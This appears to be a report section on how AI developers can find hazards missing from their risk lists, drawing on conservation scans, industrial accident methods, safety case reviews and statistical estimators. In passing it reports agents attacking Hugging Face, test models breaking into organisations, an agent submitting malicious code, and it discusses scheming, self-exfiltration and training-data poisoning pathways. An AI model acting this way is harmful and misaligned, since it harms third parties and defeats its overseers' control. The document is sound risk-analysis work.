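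### What became of the 2009 issues

Ten years after the first scan, its organisers traced each of the 15 topics through the scientific literature and the news. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) judged that five had had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a low effect, and three had not emerged. That means 11 of the 15 (73%) had at least moderate effects, which is a good result for topics chosen because few people had heard of them. It is less impressive than Sutherland and Ockendon's summary that "almost all" the issues had increased in importance.

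The review has other weaknesses as evidence of accuracy. The people who ran the scan also assessed its results, and a topic can become prominent in the news without affecting wildlife much. The 73% figure also has no baseline. If most obscure topics in science grow over a decade, a panel that picked 15 at random might have done nearly as well. The organisers could test this with little effort by checking in 2036 whether the 15 issues chosen in the 2026 scan grew more than the 70-plus rejected from the 88 scored.

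The review's larger gap as a test of completeness is that it followed only issues on the list. It did not cover developments between 2009 and 2019 that surprised conservationists, so it measures false alarms but not omissions. The 2026 scan includes at least one surprise. Models had projected that the surface of the polar Southern Ocean would keep getting less salty, but satellite observations show that the trend has reversed since 2015. Scientists learned of the reversal by measuring the ocean, about a decade after it began.

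Even judging whether a listed issue came true can be difficult. The 2016 scan included artificial superintelligence and the question of how its developers were addressing environmental considerations. Sutherland and colleagues now cite the issue as one that has developed rapidly, but the developments they describe are ordinary uses of AI in conservation, such as identifying species and analysing sound recordings. These match the issue's heading closely but its details much less, as was the case with OpenAI's forecast that a model might escape its controls.

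A warning may also look false because people acted on it. The 2016 scan raised the possibility of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether a scan influenced what happened to an issue.

Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes scanning as meant to improve preparedness, not accuracy. That is a reasonable defence in such cases, but it needs to be tested by whether anyone prepared. *Ten Years On* has some evidence on this. Among 12 conservation organisations, the share working on a topic rose for nine of the 15 topics and fell for six. Their awareness of most topics had increased, but the review cannot show how much of that was due to the scan.

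### Foresight about AI

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must do some horizon scanning. Measure 3.1 requires them to gather information that is not tied to their own model, using methods such as literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts of general trends, expert panels and consultations with the people affected. Developers choose which methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them. They gather this information for each systemic risk they have already identified, but must also consider it when they next draw up their list of candidate risks.

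The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is the closest thing AI has to an annual scan. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and AISI provides part of its secretariat. Unlike the conservation scans, it summarises existing research, so a hazard has to appear in the literature before it can appear in the report. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A synthesis of published evidence mostly helps with the second risk, because it lets policymakers learn more quickly what researchers already know.

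Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The decision was sensible, since other bodies study those subjects, but a developer that used the new edition as a checklist would miss all four, though they are no less important than before.

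The new edition draws on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records. The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, hazards that depend on a particular capability will tend to arrive before the developer expects them. AISI made a similar mistake when it accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and was slow to revisit the decision as models improved.

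Forecasters also answer only the questions they are asked. A panel can help decide when a listed hazard needs attention, for example by estimating when a model will be able to find most software flaws. It will not bring up a hazard that nobody asked about, such as agents leaving each other notes.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) looked about five years ahead and warned of automated phishing, synthetic voices that impersonate people, and AI that helps with hacking. Much of this has happened. Bengio and colleagues report that people now use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and hacking, although systematic data on how common and how severe the scams and similar abuses are remain limited. The 2018 forecast was good on malicious use but covered nothing else. A developer that relied on it alone would have missed two of the most serious incidents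 of 2026, neither of which involved a malicious user: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests.

### The EU's expert alerts

The AI Act lets a Scientific Panel of outside experts send formal alerts to the AI Office. According to *Article 90*, the European Commission's online guide to that part of the Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk or thinks that a model meets the conditions for stricter regulation.

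Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models until August 2026, when it would gain full powers to investigate. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel was in place for only about two of the twelve months it was supposed to cover. No alert appears to be public as of early October 2026, though the panel may have sent alerts that were not published.

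On either ground, an alert has to concern a particular model. This suits early detection, where the experts can point to something a model has done, better than foresight, because a hazard that might arise in the next generation of models can't yet be tied to a particular model. The panel can still raise such a hazard through its ordinary advice to the AI Office, which developers must consider under the Code.

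### Records that nobody consulted

Early detection of AI hazards relies on several sources. Public incident databases collect press and volunteer reports, AI companies publish analyses of criminals who misuse their models, and developers monitor how their customers react. Each source misses some hazards. A company can see misuse on its own service but not what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, and the public databases over-represent events that attracted attention.

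Near misses are more common than disasters, so they should be the richest source of information about hazards, but they are also the easiest to keep private. One of AISI's test agents tried to slip code into an open-source project, but a person rejected it before it did harm, and outsiders know this because AISI published a report. Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that companies would benefit from knowing about each other's near misses.

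The records help only if the people who write the hazard list read them. Two industrial accidents in Europe illustrate this problem. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 30 people and causing €1.5 billion in damage. In 2005 a cloud of fuel vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in England, causing £1 billion in damage but no deaths. Both sites had official safety reports, but Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues (2013) point out in *DyPASI Methodology* that the worst event considered was a fire in the ammonium nitrate store at Toulouse and a burning pool of petrol at Buncefield.

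Neither type of explosion was new. Ammonium nitrate had exploded at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City and Brest in 1947. Vapour clouds had exploded at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s. Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, call such events "unknown knowns", meaning things that analysts do not realise they could find out. An "unknown unknown" has never happened or has left no record. They add that experienced safety professionals may overlook an accident type that specialists know well, because they lack experience of it. In the terms used for AI developers' lists, both explosions were omitted hazards.

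### Feeding warnings back into a hazard study

In response, Paltrinieri and colleagues developed the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification (DyPASI). This five-step method adds a search for past events to an ordinary hazard study.

In step 0, the team draws conventional bow-tie diagrams. Each has a critical event in the middle, such as a leak from a tank, with possible causes on the left and consequences on the right. In step 1, the team searches accident databases and research papers for events that might be missing from the diagrams. For a depot like Buncefield, the search terms included "oil depot", "tank" and "gasoline".

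In step 2, the team decides which findings matter by their relevance and the severity of their possible consequences, on a scale from near miss to disaster. For petrol storage tanks, a search found ten records of vapour cloud explosions, 30 of fires and other explosions, 27 of leaks and spills, six of natural events and six of malicious attacks. The team ranked vapour cloud explosions first because of their severity, although they were third in frequency.

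In step 3, the team turns each important finding into a chain of causes and consequences and adds it to the diagrams, without repeating the whole study. In step 4, it colors the safeguards on each chain green if they worked in past events, orange if they failed at least once, and red if they are new proposals.

Paltrinieri and colleagues tried the method on Toulouse and Buncefield after the explosions, when they knew what a good search should find, so their results are weak evidence that a team would have found the same things beforehand. Still, seven of the nine similar events they list for Buncefield happened before 2005, and a team would not have needed hindsight to search for "oil depot". It is more plausible that nobody searched than that the search was hard.

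The same procedure would suit a coding agent. Step 0 would be the 216-row table from the guided hazard study, which depends on a diagram that may lack a connection. The team would then search for incidents involving agents with similar tools, and in the reports on Hugging Face it would find the service the agents fetched software from. In step 3, the team would add that service to the diagram.

### Looking for a precedent under another name

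A new technology has few accidents of its own to search for. DyPASI's trial on carbon capture, in which companies store carbon dioxide underground instead of releasing it, suggests that analysts can search for accidents involving the same substance instead. The analysts found 62 incidents before 2000 in which people had used carbon dioxide to put out fires, and natural releases such as the one at Lake Nyos in Cameroon in 1986. They also used an existing study of the industry's hazards. Their diagram for a leaking pipeline included a scenario that conventional studies can overlook, in which the gas escapes slowly, collects near the ground because it is heavier than air, and poisons people.

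AI developers could search in the same way for conditions that their systems share with older ones. A search for "language model" would miss the Flash Crash of 2010, but a search for automated programs that react to each other would probably find it. Choosing the terms is difficult because analysts may disagree about whether a trading algorithm has anything in common with a coding agent, whereas carbon dioxide is the same substance in a volcanic lake as anywhere else. Paltrinieri and colleagues warn that judging relevance requires more care for new technologies.

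Ranking by severity also creates a problem when the record is short. If a team scores each event by what happened, a hazard that has caused only near misses so far will rank last, however bad the next event could be. To avoid this, AISI's team would have to score its agent's malicious code by what would have happened if the maintainer had accepted it.

DyPASI can find only what somebody has recorded. For unknown unknowns, Paltrinieri and colleagues pair it with early-warning indicators that describe the organisation rather than the accident. For an oil depot, these include the staff's average years of experience with the system, the number of safety report reviews in five years, and the share of past events that the reviewers considered. They reason that many unforeseen accidents arise from the same conditions, such as poor communication and low awareness of risk. They claim that tracking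 these conditions makes unknown unknowns less likely, but they illustrate the idea with a table of indicators and do not measure its effect. An AI developer would do badly on at least the first indicator, because nobody has years of experience with a model that is a few months old.

### Volume, fashion and missing probabilities

Critics object that scans produce more signals than anyone can follow up. The search on one type of petrol tank returned 79 records, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would have far more. The conservation scans show that a panel can reduce 96 issues to 15 with a few days' work from each member, but any of the rejected issues may turn out to matter. OpenAI's experience suggests that volume is not always the main difficulty. The company had several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and staff looked into some of them, but it lacked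 a step like DyPASI's step 3 that would have required somebody to add "agents cooperate through a shared service" to the risk model.

A second objection is that panels choose fashionable topics. Three of the 15 issues in the 2026 conservation scan are about AI, which gives the objection some support. The protocol includes safeguards, such as private scoring and the rule against well-known issues. *Ten Years On* also found little evidence that participants' expertise was related to the topics they chose over ten years. This suggests that members were not simply promoting their own specialties, but it would not reveal a fashion they all shared. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find members with a good grasp of new technologies. An AI panel might have the opposite problem, with plenty of engineers and too few people who know how lonely teenagers or hospital clerks, for example,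 use chatbots.

A scan also gives no probabilities. A conservation issue's score combines novelty with impact, so readers can't tell from it how likely the harm is. Of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, a scan supplies only the scenario. For some issues, leaving out a probability is honest. The 2026 scan includes the risk of "mirror" cells, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which might evade immune systems and existing drugs. Nobody knows whether anyone can make one, so a precise probability would be little more than a guess.

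A developer can respond usefully to a hazard without knowing its probability. For example, it can add a test for agents leaving each other messages before it has estimated how often they will do so, and the test may provide that estimate. Deciding whether to hold back a release until the test is finished is harder, because the developer must weigh a known delay against a hazard of unknown size.

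## Can anyone tell how much a list still misses?

A developer can ask outsiders to look for hazards missing from its list. They can identify a missing hazard but can't say how many others remain. The developer can also use its own search results, such as the number of kinds of failure found only once, to estimate how many hazards are missing. These estimates don't identify the missing hazards, and AI testing violates most of the assumptions behind them.

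### Six reviewers and one safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind said a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and have a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements.

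The argument includes a claim of completeness. If every pathway to severe harm needs both abilities, tests for them cover even the pathways nobody has imagined. Six reviewers examined this claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that their first impressions wouldn't influence one another.

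The reviewers had to fill in much that DeepMind had left out. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they set it at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was unclear whether "internal" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had also not described the system around the model, so the reviewers drew one with eleven components, including the model's memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who can intervene. DeepMind's tests had covered only one of these, the language model itself.

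The reviewers then worked out their own pathways, which fall into two classes. In the first, a model now in use weakens the company's defences and a more capable successor exploits the weakness. A model that helps to maintain safety tests might loosen a scoring threshold, or staff might rely on AI-written code until nobody understands it. In the second, the model causes the harm directly. A researcher might test an agent in a sandbox that has privileged credentials and unrestricted internet access, or an engineer might let a coding agent change server settings and trigger a widespread failure of Google's cloud services. The reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help in these last two scenarios but were not necessary, so a model could fail DeepMind's tests for these abilities and still cause the harm.

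They also looked for past counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

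Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe by their definition. Although DeepMind's safety case was about scheming, its main claim was broader, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this wording deliberately because it expected oversight to prevent harm of any kind. CrowdStrike is good evidence against that expectation, even though it was an accident, as was Knight Capital.

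DeepMind played a small part in the review. It clarified the main claim beforehand and had the chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers call their paper only a first response, and say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

The review is dated 27 April 2026, and events soon supported two of its entries. In one, the reviewers warned that many copies of a model, each with limited access, might communicate through shared resources and do together what none could do alone. OpenAI's agents did this in July. The other entry, a badly configured sandbox, resembles the test range in which Anthropic's models reached real companies. However, the reviewers put the warning about cooperating copies in an appendix, among several items marked for further investigation, and did not know whether copies could communicate.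 They criticised DeepMind for giving no argument that its three threat models were complete, but they found their own pathways by brainstorming and developed only a few in detail.

### Eight pathways at Anthropic

METR has had closer access to a developer. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic had listed eight pathways, such as the model poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company's control. METR agreed that if all eight contributed little risk, the overall risk of sabotage was low. METR thus in effect accepted the list as complete enough, but the review does not explain how it checked for other pathways.

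METR's review did find smaller gaps. Anthropic's argument against the risk of sabotage at other AI developers depended on no other major developer using Claude on a large scale. Anthropic stated this condition in its 2025 report but left it out in 2026, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. An earlier version of the review also objected that Anthropic looked for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, although other stages of training might produce it too. That version also objected that Anthropic had assumed away misalignment that spreads between models outside the company and then reaches those inside. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped both objections along with seven others.

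METR remained uneasy about undetected behaviour. It knew of several kinds of misconduct that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more, some of them worse. The inference is sound, because when a second search finds many things that the first one missed, there is reason to expect that both missed others.

In another review, METR (2026) found a missing pathway in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report covered whether a model could fully automate research and development, but not whether it could greatly speed up AI research before then. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR kept the objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which takes account of the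 changes it expected Anthropic to make, so an outsider can identify a missing pathway without getting the developer to add it.

Outside review also depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the sabotage review, although the only change Anthropic prompted was to the wording of one minor issue. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

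### How much two teams overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults a program contains from the overlap between the faults that independent inspectors find.

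Suppose two teams list the hazards of the same AI product. Team A finds 30 and team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team A therefore found half of team B's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is 60:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of entries they share. The teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, so about 18 of the estimated 60 remain unidentified.

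The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently, that all the hazards were about equally easy to find, and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same hazard. AI teams are rarely independent, because they use the same published taxonomies, read the same incident reports and may ask the same language model for suggestions. As a result, both teams tend to find the familiar hazards and miss the unfamiliar ones.

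Suppose a product has 40 familiar hazards, of which each team finds half, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which each finds a tenth. On average, each team lists 30 hazards, and the two lists share 10 familiar hazards and one unfamiliar one. The formula estimates a total of 30 × 30 / 11, or about 82, when the true total is 140. Together the teams list 49 hazards, so they would think 33 were missing, when 91 are. This error is dangerous because the more alike the teams are, the more complete their lists appear.

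Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the people comparing the lists recognise only nine of the 12 shared hazards, because the wording differs, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. For the warfarin clinic's two lists of 61 and 72 risks, the formula gives a total of about 258 if only full matches count and 157 if partial matches count too. If two teams divide the subject, with one taking cyber risks and the other biological ones, their lists may not overlap at all, and the formula then gives no usable answer.

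An estimate of how many hazards are missing also doesn't measure how much risk is missing. A developer that multiplied its modelled risk by 60/42 would be assuming that the missing hazards are as dangerous on average as the ones the teams found. They may be less dangerous, because rare events are easier to overlook, or much more dangerous.

### Kinds of failure seen only once

The second estimator needs only one set of observations. Good described it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the problem was breaking codes, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose that testers have recorded 200 failures of an AI system and sorted them into kinds, and that 15 kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

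$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{15}{200} = 7.5\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of failures. To see why, take any one of the 200 failures away and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. It would have been new only if its kind occurred once, which is true of 15 of the 200.

The 7.5% is a share of failures, not of sessions. If 2% of sessions contain a failure, about 0.15% of sessions, or 1,500 in every million, will contain a new kind of failure.

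The estimate also assumes that the failures are independent, that they come from the same mixture of tasks as real use, and that they are sorted sensibly into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as distinct inflates the count of things seen once, and so the estimate of what remains unseen. Grouping more failures together lowers the estimate. If the testers decide that ten of the 15 single failures are examples of "deception", a kind they have already seen many times, the estimate falls to 2.5% although the system has not changed.

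Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the same fraction to companies about to release software. Each report from a beta tester is a draw from the population of users, and the fraction estimates the chance that a user will meet a defect nobody has reported. They call it a conservative upper bound because some defects seen once are known defects that happened to come up once. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%.

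However, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the same simulation, it was too low in 47% of samples. This matters because a company makes its release decision once, with one sample. The estimate is also zero whenever no kind of failure has occurred exactly once, including when a short test finds no failures.

A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. If 15 kinds have occurred once and 10 have occurred twice, Chao's lower bound is

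$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 10} = 11.25$$

so at least about 11 kinds have yet to appear. The reasoning is short. Suppose that kind $i$ turns up $\lambda_i$ times on average in a sample of this size. If failures arrive at random, the chance that it turns up no times is $e^{-\lambda_i}$, once $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$, and twice $\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}/2$. Adding these over all kinds gives the expected values of $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a general rule about sums of products, then gives $f_1^2 \le f_0 \times 2f_2$.

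The two sides are equal when every kind is equally common. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number is larger, perhaps much larger. If the system also had 1,000 unknown kinds of failure, each responsible for one failure in a million, there would be an 82% chance that none of them appeared among 200 failures, in which case the formula would still give 11. That would be correct as a lower bound, because 1,011 is at least 11, but very misleading as an estimate. Over-splitting raises the bound. If five of the 15 single failures are rewordings of others already counted, removing them lowers it from 11 to 5.

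### Software testing as a hunt for species

Ecologists use these formulas with species as the kinds. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any break it. Here a species can be a path through the program's code, and the tool counts the paths that only one input has taken. In one campaign, the estimated chance that the next input would discover something new fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. A security researcher can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

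Counting paths works even when a test finds no errors, because there are always paths to count. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when a campaign has exposed no errors, the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error. The same approach can forecast how many new paths a longer campaign would find, which helps a team judge whether another week of testing is worth paying for.

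AI testers could copy this by counting kinds of behaviour, harmful or not. A team could sort an agent's sessions by which tools it used and in what order, and track how often a new sequence appears. It could then learn something even from a thousand sessions without a failure. But an agent may use the same tools in the same order to help a customer or to steal from them, so the sequences would have to include whatever makes an action harmful.

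Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also object that the chance of a fuzzer hitting a bug depends on how the tool generates inputs, and doesn't measure how many people will encounter the bug. A bug on the sign-in screen affects far more users than ten bugs in an obscure menu, but a fuzzer may find the obscure ones more easily. Any estimate describes the source of its sample, so an estimate from artificial tests doesn't describe what users will encounter.

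### Knowing when to stop

Developers usually check results as they come in and stop when these seem good enough, rather than testing for a fixed period. If they check a fluctuating estimate of how much the list still misses every day and stop the first time it falls below 5%, they will often stop when the estimate is too low by chance. Li and colleagues devised a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

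One method for deciding when to stop testing works like a betting game. A gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next testing session is below 10%. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each session with one cuts it to a tenth. If the chance is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. In a fair or losing game, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the money reaches 20 times the stake, the developer can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is now below 10%. In this version, 32 sessions in a row without a new kind are enough. The real method spreads the stake over many starting times and bet sizes, because new failures are common early in testing and would quickly ruin a gambler who started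 at once.

One experiment used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than one in ten further sessions would show a new kind of failure. With an inexpensive automated judge whose labels were only sometimes checked, it took 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions. One session in ten is a weak guarantee for a product with many users, although most of these failures were presumably ordinary coding mistakes. The experiment also treated every session that an earlier judge had scored at 70 or above as free of failures, so it could not count harm done during a successful task.

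### Why red-team findings are a poor sample

No work published in 2026 seems to have applied any of the three estimators to the findings of an adversarial red team. The study of coding agents comes closest, but its sessions came from ordinary users. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good–Turing reasoning to measure how much of a machine-learning system's working conditions its data covers too thinly, but it also concerns normal use. Red-teaming research uses "coverage" differently. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), the coverage score is the number of threat categories, out of a fixed six, in which the system found a weakness, so even a full score doesn't show whether the list is missing a category.

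The estimators do not transfer easily because red teams search for flaws deliberately. A tester who has found a flaw usually reports it once and moves on, so nearly every kind appears once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next flaw will be a new kind comes close to 100%. An automated attacker repeats whatever worked, so it finds the same few kinds many times and the estimate is close to zero. Both estimates depend more on how the search was done than on the model.

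To correct for differences between tests and real use, Li and colleagues weight each session by how much more or less often it would occur in real use than in testing. But the developer must know that ratio, and nobody knows how often real users will send an elaborate prompt a red team has just invented. The method also assumes that sessions are independent, and they leave groups of interacting agents to future work. At AISI, later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs in which agents misbehaved were not independent.

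A developer could still learn something from these methods. OpenAI's replay of its customers' past conversations through a new model comes much closer to a random sample of use, so its auditors could count the kinds of misbehaviour they see only once. Two red teams could also work without seeing each other's findings and then compare them. Their overlap would probably overstate how much they had found, so the result would be a rough minimum for what they missed. This would take little extra work, because the teams would be working anyway. The method needs only separate lists, and DeepMind's six reviewers had already written separate lists of doubts.

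### Behaviour too rare for the test

The estimators extrapolate from failures that have already occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast behaviour that may never occur in a test but will occur among billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test question produces a particular bad behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis, even when that probability is tiny. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions, so a developer can extend the trend to more questions than it tested.

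In a hypothetical example, the question most likely to produce the behaviour has a 0.001% chance of doing so in a test of 1,000 questions, and a 0.01% chance in a test of 10,000. If the trend holds, the worst of a million questions will have a 1% chance, and a user who asks that question a few hundred times will probably get the behaviour. Jones and colleagues report accurate forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they tested.

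This is clearly better than waiting for the behaviour to happen. The method can show that a listed hazard is more likely than it seemed, but it cannot find an unlisted one, because somebody must name the behaviour first. The forecast also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, which may not be true once people learn what a new model can do.

There may be no data at all on catastrophes that nobody has listed. If a developer runs 3,000 independent sessions and sees no disaster, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which is not very reassuring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound treats trivial and terrible failures alike, and that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too unlikely to detect could do unlimited damage.

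## How should a release decision allow for hazards nobody has listed?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even though the developer's list of hazards is incomplete, and statistical estimates of what is missing are too weak to settle that decision. Engineers in older industries face the same problem. NASA has tried to estimate the risk from unlisted hazards and add it to the calculated risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies more on safeguards and monitoring that help regardless of what goes wrong. AI developers can borrow more from the NRC, though NASA's figures show how large the risk from unlisted hazards can be.

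### NASA's margin

NASA sets a safety threshold for a new spacecraft, which is the highest probability of losing the crew, from all causes, that it will tolerate. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers only the causes that analysts have modelled. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out that comparing the PRA result directly with the threshold assumes that the other causes hardly matter. They call these other causes "unknown and underappreciated" risks, which include hazards that people knew about but took too lightly.

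Their most detailed case is the Space Shuttle. After its two fatal accidents, analysts used an up-to-date probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how dangerous each launch had been. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at 1 in 12. In 1982, a consultancy had estimated the Shuttle's risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which was at least 80 times too low. A 1983 analysis that made more use of data gave 1 in 35.

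Benjamin and colleagues then asked what a detailed PRA could have found at the time. One of them took the up-to-date model and reset the probabilities of the two accident types as if neither accident had happened. Just before the 25th flight, in which Challenger was lost, the actual risk was about five times what such a PRA would have given, and by the 87th flight it was about three times. These ratios are reconstructions, because nobody did the detailed PRA in the 1980s. They also mostly reflect neglect of known hazards, since NASA knew before the accidents that the boosters' seals could fail in the cold and that loose foam could damage the orbiter.

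Nuclear reactors give a similar figure. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it, though three cores melted. Counting each melt separately would raise the factor to nearly seven. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate.

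Rocket launches provide far more data. Across 19 rocket families, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. These are observed failure rates, so they don't show how wrong anyone's estimate was, but they do suggest that early flights expose many hidden faults. For the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied closely, the chance of loss halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each fault they found.

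From these records they derived a margin ratio, the missing risk divided by the calculated risk.

| Margin ratio | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling |
| About 1 | New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule |
| About 2 | New technology with moderate time pressure, or with significant time pressure but safety still first |
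| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond what the designers understand, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule |

If $P$ is the calculated risk, $r$ the margin ratio and $T$ the threshold, the system passes when

$$P \times (1 + r) \le T$$

Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of losing the crew and the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gives 0.5%. The system passes if the two figures are compared directly. A margin ratio of 4 puts the missing risk at four times the calculated risk, or 2%, so the total is 2.5% and the system fails. For the system to pass, the engineers would have to reduce the calculated risk to 0.2%.

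Multiplying the calculated risk makes sense only if the missing risk tends to rise and fall with it. Benjamin and colleagues argue that it often does, because many repairs protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues concede that a repair aimed narrowly at one scenario would not have this effect.

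### A branch for unknown causes

In an ordinary fault tree, a system fails if any of the listed causes occurs. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) account for unlisted causes by adding a branch, "unknown failure causes", to the whole system and to any of its parts.

Nobody can calculate the new branch from its components, so they work backwards. If $P_T$ is the probability of failure from any cause and $P_K$ the probability from known causes, and the two groups of causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

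$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}$$

In their example, the PRA gives 10% and experience with similar systems suggests 30%, so the unknown branch is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. They treat each number as a range and use Bayes' theorem to update the overall estimate with the PRA.

In this example, the revision raised the estimate only from 30% to 32%. A small change was almost guaranteed, because the example also used the assumption that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of this kind finds about 30% of the true risk, so the PRA's 10% implied a true risk of about 33%. The result depends mainly on what the experts believed beforehand. The method can still change a decision, though. In a presentation of the paper, Everett and Dezfuli showed a case in which the PRA alone gives high confidence that the risk is acceptable, while the revised estimate indicates that the risk is probably too high.

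The explicit branch also lets analysts use evidence from successful operation. A run of flights without failure barely changes the estimates for known causes, which are based on component data, but it is strong evidence against a high probability of failure from unknown causes. Critics might object to having to estimate completeness for every part of the model, but Everett and Dezfuli reply that analysts already do this in an ordinary PRA by assuming every part is 100% complete.

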